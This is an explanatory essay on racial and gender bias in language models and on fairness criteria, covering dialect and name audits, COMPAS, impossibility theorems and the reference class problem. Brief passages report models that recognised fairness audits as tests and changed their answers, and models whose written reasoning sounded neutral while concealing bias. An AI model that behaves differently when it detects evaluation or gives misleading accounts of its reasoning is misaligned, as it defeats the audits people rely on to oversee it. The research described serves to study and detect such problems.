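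The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives the models associated most strongly with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in comparable surveys of Americans since 1933. But when prompts mentioned African Americans openly, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English texts and 22.8 per cent with standard English texts.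 Further tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not fully explain the results.

These percentages show that dialect can change a model's choice when the model has almost no other information. Courts do not decide cases from one tweet, so the percentages do not estimate what a model would do with a full case file.

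Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, the models were on average 30.5 percentage points less likely to call the writer hireable and 17.9 points less likely to call them intelligent. The hireability gap appeared in all 19 models and was statistically significant in 14.

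The largest gap, 77.4 points, was for professional tone. It is harder to interpret, because a model's ratings could accurately reflect the fact that many employers consider the dialect unprofessional. That would not excuse the lower ratings for intelligence. The size of the gaps may also depend on the texts. Most questions had only 15 pairs, and Törnberg systematically wrote features of the dialect into them. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produced stronger stereotypes.

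Names had the opposite effect to dialect on hiring judgements. All 19 models were more likely to call people with Black names hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, and for Arab names the gap was 7.6 points. But the models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points. An audit that tested only how names affect hiring would have missed both the lower self-discipline ratings and the effect of dialect.

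The way a question is set up also affects how differently models rate dialects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate traits such as intelligence and rudeness from 1 to 5. The gap between dialects was larger when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

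Kondapally and colleagues present this last result as contrary to earlier work, in which models produced positive stereotypes when race was mentioned openly. But the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues attached a label to text already in the dialect. A model could answer the general question favourably and still rate the labelled text harshly.

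### Hiring, lending and medical judgements

Most audits of language models in hiring use the design that Weinberger defends, changing the name on an application and keeping the rest the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 2.12 per cent of all pairs. For comparison, distinctively Black names lowered the rate of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points in a field experiment of more than 83,000 applications that Keita and colleagues cite.

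Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused the reversal. This is plausible, but only one of their models is from before 2024, and they did not compare versions of a model with and without the later training.

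More realistic prompts can produce larger gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring tests in which models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias. They then added details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, although every prompt warned against discrimination. Models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network when the résumé had no name. Their written reasoning sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

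The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on what it is asked. In a study by Keita and colleagues, five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. Part of the difference came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the male and female versions of 300 résumés had identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models if the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. They raised it in only one of four if the prompt described a senior expert.

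Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical triage to five newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), again changing names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white-named applicants, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

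This result is informative because Vohra and Ravikiran also checked how small an effect they could detect. In all three areas, they could rule out a difference in ratings for Black names as large as the 0.09 points on a five-point scale that an earlier study had found. But when models ranked candidates for loans or medical care, the data were too imprecise to rule out the earlier study's largest ranking gap. The experiment used only 12 basic profiles in each area and signalled race only through names.

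They also found that the design of an audit can affect its result. When four candidates had identical applications apart from their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was 2 per cent. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

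Unnecessary medical procedures can harm patients, so a model that recommends more care for a disadvantaged group is not simply favouring it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

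The direction of bias also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote.

### What later training changes

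Researchers can compare models before and after later training to find out whether it removes associations or only stops models from expressing them openly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had also learned from human feedback. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B. For an explicit test, they asked how far the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to something bad, such as a weapon. For an implicit test, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with good and bad words, where random matching would score 50 per cent.

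| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5: adjectives for African Americans, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5: adjectives for speakers of the dialect, same scale | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Llama 3 70B: bias on explicit questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 70B: bias on implicit matching | 64.1% | 91.4% |

In both studies, open bias fell sharply. The small change for dialect speakers was not statistically significant, and bias in the matching test rose.

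Sun and colleagues explain the rise using the model's internal activity. After training, the model was less likely to represent "black" and "white" as races when the context was ambiguous, and more likely to represent them as colours. They think the colour reading failed to trigger the safeguards the model had learned. But if the model was treating the words as colours, some of its answers may reflect the use of black as a symbol of evil rather than a stereotype of Black people. When the researchers used names that indicated race instead, the trained model scored 38.5 per cent, which is below chance. The results for dialect are therefore stronger evidence that racial associations survive training.

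These dialect stereotypes may persist because developers have not trained models against them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that commonly used collections of human feedback contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. This reduced the bias for some traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared two tweets.

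Another approach is to change a model's internal activity while it is running. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in that activity that distinguished Black from white candidates and male from female ones. For every candidate, they set the activity along those directions to the midpoint between the groups, so that the model could no longer use the differences. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, even when college affiliation was the only clue to race. The change had little effect on general ability in some models but lowered the Gemma 3 models' scores on a standard knowledge test by 1 to 3.7 per cent.

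Sun and colleagues did the reverse, inserting activity associated with race into a smaller Llama 3 model, and its bias on the matching test fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The two results are compatible if later training has taught models to respond favourably when they represent someone as Black. That response would have given Black candidates an advantage in the hiring tests, so removing the information about race reduced the gap. It would have been missing from the matching test until Sun and colleagues added the information, which reduced the bias. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested dialect.

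## Why fairness criteria conflict

A model that has learned no stereotypes can still treat two groups equally by one measure of error and unequally by another. Researchers in educational testing met this problem long before computer scientists did. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how, in the 1960s and 1970s, they proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that these definitions could not all hold at once. The problem became famous in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS.

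### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire and criminal history but not race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

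| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

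ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was equally predictive for both groups, since about six in ten people with higher-risk scores in each group had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both claims on almost the same data. She also found that people with the same score had a new arrest about equally often in both groups, and that the gaps in error rates persisted wherever she set the cut-off for "high risk".

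The two measures are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified". But 45 per cent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had received higher-risk scores. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores, 805 (37 per cent) had no new arrest. The figure for white defendants is 41 per cent, so by this measure higher-risk scores were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

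According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), *ProPublica* also misapplied the two-year cut-off in its data, which raised the share of all defendants with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The positive predictive values in the table are therefore too high. But the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity *ProPublica* reported remains.

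The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from a judge's point of view and biased from a defendant's. The judge wants to know how likely someone with a given score is to be arrested again, while a defendant who will not be arrested again wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let n be the number of people in a group and p its base rate. Each person belongs in one of four cells:

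| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | TP (true positives) | FN (false negatives) | pn |
| Lacks the outcome | FP (false positives) | TN (true negatives) | (1 − p)n |

Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value.

1. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome, so TP = (1 − FNR) × pn.
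2. Among flagged people, those with and without the outcome are in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − p)n.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and that both groups have a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent.

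| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The model flags more people in group A, so it makes more false positives there. Group A also has fewer people without the outcome, which raises its false positive rate further.

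A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. To bring A's false positive rate down to 13 per cent without changing either PPV, the model would have to miss 70 per cent of the people in A who have the outcome. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would also need a false negative rate of about 70 per cent for Black defendants if their false positive rate were to match that of white defendants. The developer could instead set both error rates at 30 per cent in each group, but the PPV would then be 70 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for someone in B.

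The choice of fairness criterion affects how long people spend in jail. If a higher-risk score added one year to a sentence, the average extra time served by people who were not rearrested would equal their group's false positive rate, in years. On the COMPAS figures, this average would be 78 days longer for Black defendants than for white ones.

Different base rates made some gap unavoidable in Broward County, but they did not determine its size. If COMPAS's overall PPV (62 per cent) and FNR (35 per cent) had applied to both groups, the identity gives false positive rates of 43 and 26 per cent. The actual gap was wider, and false negative rates also differed by 20 points. These gaps also depended on how the scores were spread within each group and where the cut-off fell.

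### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a fraction r of the people with score r have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
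- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups, and each group must satisfy

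(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of 50 per cent, this means x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 30 per cent, it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold at once only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value to predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

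Requiring the model to flag the same share of each group also conflicts with the other criteria. With both error rates at 30 per cent, the model in the example flags 50 per cent of A and 42 per cent of B. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, if a model has equal error rates across groups and flags the same share of each group, its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

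One apparent conflict can be resolved. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Suppose half of group A score 0.7 and half score 0.3, while 42 per cent of group B score 0.5 and the rest score about 0.16. These scores can be calibrated in both groups, and flagging everyone who scores above 0.4 gives false positive and false negative rates of 30 per cent in each. The theorem still holds, since people with the outcome have higher average scores in A. The risk among flagged people also still differs, at 70 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B.

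### How much a small tolerance helps

Few institutions need two rates to be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise found that the impossibility weakens gradually as the requirements become looser. Neither result rules out meeting the criteria to within a few percentage points.

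Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for two groups with different base rates. When they allowed each measure to differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

A small tolerance helps more when the model predicts well. Suppose groups A and B have the earlier base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. If the PPV is 75 per cent in A and 70 in B, and the FNR is 40 per cent in A and 35 in B, the false positive rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the gap between them is outside the tolerance. If the PPVs are 85 and 80 per cent and the FNRs stay the same, the false positive rates are 11 and 7 per cent, and the gap is within the tolerance. COMPAS has a PPV of about 60 per cent,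 which is in the range where a small tolerance helps least.

Bell and colleagues also looked for approximately fair selections in five real data sets, assuming that 30 per cent of the people selected would be false positives. For mathematics results in Ukraine, where base rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 12 points, such selections existed at sizes from 5 to 90 per cent of all pupils. For German results, where the gap was 18 points, there were none. The experiment shows that approximately fair selections often exist, but the search program used every pupil's result to find them, and a school or a bank would have to do so without knowing the outcomes.

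### When the recorded base rates are wrong

The theorems apply to the recorded outcome, which in Broward County was a new arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often, recorded base rates can differ even when the groups offend equally, as in the earlier example.

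Part of the conflict may therefore come from poor measurement. Suppose the recorded base rates are 50 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, but police missed 100 offenders in B and none in A, so B's true rate is 40 per cent. A tool with a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent, measured against true outcomes, would have false positive rates of 30 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. On the recorded base rates, the gap would be 17 points. Better records would remove 7 of these, and the other 10 come from a real difference in offending. If police had missed 200 offenders in B, the true base rates would be equal, and the tool could have the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate in both groups.

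Correcting the records could also widen the gap, if the missed offenders were mostly in A. The direction of the error can differ between drug offences and violent crimes, as the earlier figures on American arrests showed. Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates either, as Fogliato and colleagues' calculation for COMPAS showed.

Better information about individuals would also help, by making the tool's predictions more accurate. If the positive predictive value rose to 90 per cent and the false negative rate fell to 10 per cent, groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent would have false positive rates of 10 and 4 per cent. But whether someone reoffends depends partly on events after the prediction, such as losing a job, so some of the gap between the groups' false positive rates would remain.

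The legal scholar Mayson distinguishes racial disparity caused by law enforcement practice from disparity in crime rates. A survey of victims might correct for the first kind. But if poverty or segregation has made one group more likely to offend, the difference will remain even in accurate records, and the fairness criteria will keep conflicting until those conditions change.

### Is calibration the only requirement?

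A conflict between criteria is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven criteria and argues that none except perhaps calibration within groups is necessary. The argument rests on an example in which an algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. Each coin has a known chance of landing heads, and the algorithm uses this chance as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above one half, and it ignores which room the person is in. Suppose two rooms hold 20 people each:

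| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of heads | 12 coins at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 coins at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

These are the rates to expect on average. Calibration is the only criterion that holds, even though the base rates are equal. Nobody could predict better, though, and the algorithm treats everyone with the same coin alike. If this algorithm is fair, unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. Hedden keeps calibration because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

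Critics reply that people are unlike coins. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's description of their reply, they accept that the other criteria are not necessary for every system but argue that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most systems in use. One important difference is that a coin's bias is all there is to know about the next toss, whereas a lender chooses which facts to collect and may have collected facts that separate good risks from bad in one group but not in the other. The error rates in Room B would be very different if someone had chosen to read the labels only in Room A. The example shows that unequal error rates do not always mean a system is unfair, but an auditor still has to find out whether they do in a given case.

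Calibration has critics as well. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not consider a lack of calibration necessarily unfair in ordinary hiring, and that we should judge algorithms the same way. For instance, an employer might add points to the test results of applicants from poor schools. Hedden's defenders could answer that the employer should instead keep the scores accurate and lower the pass mark for those applicants, which would lead to the same appointments. Hu also objects that people belong to many groups, and an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for all of them.

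Calibration is not enough for fairness, even if it is necessary, because a bank can meet it by giving everyone in a group that group's average score, as in the earlier lending example.

### The argument against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. In his example, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only each person's stride length. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. More men than women are tall, so the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted but only 20 of the 100 women who would have. To make these rates equal, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

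Long concludes that a fair procedure should give proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a wrong decision by setting the right threshold. Equalising false positive rates can lead to strange results. If a county gave money to people at high risk of a new arrest, Black defendants would need higher scores than white defendants to qualify under equal rates.

Long slightly overstates the mathematics in claiming that, with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the two rates are equal. Such exceptions depend on how scores are spread within each group, and they do not affect Long's moral point that pursuing equal rates can mean treating people with equal risk unequally.

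The more serious objection is that people who would commit no crime have an equal claim to go free, and so should have an equal chance of going free. Sune Holm used the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to defend criteria of this kind in 2022. Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the theory concerns the chances of individuals, whereas a false positive rate is an average over a group. Two groups can both have a rate of 30 per cent even if, among people who would commit no crime, everyone in one group has a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, while in the other three in ten are certain to be flagged and the rest are certain not to be.

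This answers the demand for equal averages, but people can still object to the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long accepts that thresholds should differ when a mistake harms one group more. Suppose wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad for most defendants, which puts the threshold at one half. If detention does twice as much harm to poor defendants, because they are more likely to lose their homes, their threshold should be two thirds. Fewer harmless poor people would then go to jail, and the justification for the higher threshold would be the harm to each of them.

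### Unequal errors as grounds for suspicion

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, but Hellman thinks fairness usually concerns how we treat people. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because choosing a threshold means deciding how bad each mistake is. A court should not be more willing to risk jailing harmless Black defendants than harmless white ones. COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants.

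When the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, Hellman treats this as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that it is unfair in itself. This caution is needed because the ratio also depends on base rates and on how risk is spread within each group. Hedden's algorithm uses the same threshold in both rooms, yet it makes three false positives for every false negative in Room A and only one for every false negative in Room B. The result also depends on whether we compare numbers of errors or error rates. In the example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, each group has as many false positives as false negatives, but the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1 in A and 0.43 in B.

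If an auditor can see the thresholds, comparing them directly is better than using the ratio. The ratio is more useful when a company keeps its model secret or when judges decide without stating a threshold.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that the main problems with statistical criteria come from misunderstanding what they are. If they are evidence, as his title suggests, the impossibility theorems no longer look like contradictions, because evidence often conflicts. But a sign that appears in both fair and unfair systems is weak evidence. When base rates differ, nearly every tool will have some gap in error rates or predictive value, so an auditor learns more from a gap larger than the base rates can explain.

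### Average scores and matched comparisons

Two philosophers have tried to avoid the conflict by changing what we compare. One of them, Benjamin Eva, proposes a criterion called base rate tracking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as requiring that the average scores of groups reflect their base rates. Eva argues that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. Calibrated scores meet this condition automatically.

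Base rate tracking is a weak condition. If half of a group will default, a lender could score a random half of its members 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and the average would be exactly right. Yet the condition still conflicts with the balance conditions. If people with and without the outcome have average scores of y and x in both groups, the average for a group with base rate p is x + p(y − x). The averages of two groups then differ by as much as their base rates only if y − x = 1, which again requires perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola credit this result to Stewart and colleagues in 2024.

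Fabian Beigang proposes comparing people who are alike in every respect except the protected attribute, and checking both error rates and predictive value. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 per cent of people with a prior arrest reoffend and 20 per cent of those without one do. Three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B have a prior arrest, so their base rates are again 50 and 30 per cent. A tool that flags everyone with a prior arrest has a false positive rate of 60 per cent in A and 14 per cent in B. If an auditor instead draws samples in which half of each group have a prior arrest, both groups have a false positive rate of 33 per cent, a false negative rate of 25 per cent and a PPV of 60 per cent. Matching makes the base rates equal, so the theorems no longer rule out equal error rates and equal predictive value.

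The result of a matched comparison depends on which features the auditor matches. If police arrest people in A more readily for the same behaviour, two people with one prior arrest each may have behaved differently, and matching them on arrests will hide this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some features partly make up what race is, and someone who accepts this will doubt that a Black and a white defendant can match in everything except race.

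Data from Broward County suggest that matching defendants on a few basic facts would not have removed the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. This does not fully test Beigang's proposal, because COMPAS also used questionnaire answers that she did not adjust for.

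### What the theorems leave possible

Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that almost any set of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias. Others went further and wrote that racial neutrality is unattainable. Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 that this confuses a conflict between statistics with an impossibility of fairness, and Green has since argued for a "substantive" conception of fairness that looks beyond the model. The stronger conclusion follows only if fairness requires every criterion in the theorem, a premise that Hedden, Long and Hellman all reject for different reasons.

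Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ at all in their features, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. That further test might compare something nobody has reason to equalise, such as the average length of people's surnames. Passing a checklist therefore cannot prove two groups identical, but fairness does not require them to be. They recommend choosing criteria to suit the people a system affects. They think courts may have most reason to equalise error rates, whereas employers may have more reason to select the same share of each group.

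Some useful criteria may not conflict. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates. It is unclear whether Spanning keeps enough of calibration's value, because a judge relies on a score of 0.6 meaning a risk of 60 per cent.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) takes up Otto Sahlgren's suggestion that philosophical tools for analysing feasibility would help this debate. An impossibility claim depends on which facts it holds fixed. The algebra is permanent, but base rates can change because they describe a society at a particular time. If a county's housing and employment programmes cut group A's rate of reoffending from 50 to 40 per cent, a tool with the same PPV of 70 per cent and FNR of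 30 per cent would wrongly flag 20 per cent of group A members who would not reoffend, instead of 30. The gap with group B would fall from 17 percentage points to 7 without any change to the fairness criteria.

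## From group statistics to a judgement about one person

Calibration and equal error rates compare averages over groups, but a bank decides about one applicant at a time. Suppose 100 past borrowers had a default risk score of 0.6, and 60 of them defaulted. The score was right overall, but the 20 borrowers who were self-employed defaulted less often than the rest.

| Borrowers with a score of 0.6 | People | Defaulted | Default rate |
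|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Ana, whose score is also 0.6, is self-employed. With a threshold of one half, the bank would refuse her based on the rate for everyone with her score, but lend to her based on the rate for the self-employed. Both rates are correct, and she belongs to both groups.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose statistics we use to assign a probability to one individual. John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Hans Reichenbach later named it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability faces a version of it, not only those that define probability as a frequency.

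A risk score does not avoid the problem, even though it gives each person a single number. The number depends on which features the developer chose and which people the model pooled. If a bank reads a score of 0.6 as Ana's own chance of default, it is using "people with a score of 0.6" as her reference class.

### Which group should count

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer people, so their statistics tend to be less reliable. The 40 per cent rate for self-employed people with this score comes from only 20 borrowers, so its standard error is 11 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 61 per cent.

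Some classes also cannot be ranked by narrowness, because neither contains the other. Suppose 10 of the other 80 borrowers had recently moved house, and 8 of those 10 defaulted. Ana is self-employed and has just moved. Her estimated risk is 40 per cent if the bank classes her as self-employed and 80 per cent if it classes her as a recent mover, and no past borrower was both. The narrowest class contains only Ana, whose outcome the bank is trying to predict.

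The philosopher Wesley Salmon added that we should divide a class only by features that change the probability of the outcome. We still have to find out which features those are.

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) describes a court case whose outcome depended on such a choice. In 1991, officials at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence was based on the total amount he had smuggled. The trial court multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, but that judgment was set aside because it lacked "specific evidence". The new estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Critics asked why the court should not use smugglers of every nationality, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi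 also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the statistics for toll collectors would have given a very different estimate.

### What calibration by race leaves open

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups cannot make a score mean the same thing whatever someone's race, even though people often explain its value by saying that it does.

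People belong to many groups, and a score can be calibrated in some of them and not in others. In Hu's example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of the outcome within every racial group and every age group, but not within each sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8.

| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome at a score of 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
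| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

We cannot tell from calibration by race which row to use. Emily's 8 means 80 per cent only if we assume that race is the right reference class for her. To conclude that scores mean the same thing for everybody, we have to assume that race is the right reference class for everybody, so that learning someone's sex or disability would never change our estimate. Hu thinks this assumption is very unlikely to be true.

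Calibrating a score for every possible group would remove the problem, but only a perfect predictor could do this. Any other score is miscalibrated for some group, because we can group together the people it was wrong about. Of the 100 borrowers with a score of 0.6, for instance, the 40 who repaid form a group with a default rate of zero.

This part of the argument relies on groups that nobody can identify until the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* why it is unreasonable to demand accuracy for such groups. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast looks too high for the two dry days, but nothing distinguished them from the other eight beforehand. Emily's case is more troubling because her sex is known when she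 gets her score.

A defender of calibration could reply that the claim was only about averages, meaning that a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man with the same score have the same expected risk. Hu accepts that this avoids the mistake but thinks it offers little comfort to the person being judged. That seems right from Emily's point of view, but a bank choosing a tool for thousands of people has more reason to care about averages. In the first example of miscalibration, 45 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men with a score of 0.6 defaulted. A bank that knew this and still refused everyone with that score would turn away women whose average risk was below its own threshold.

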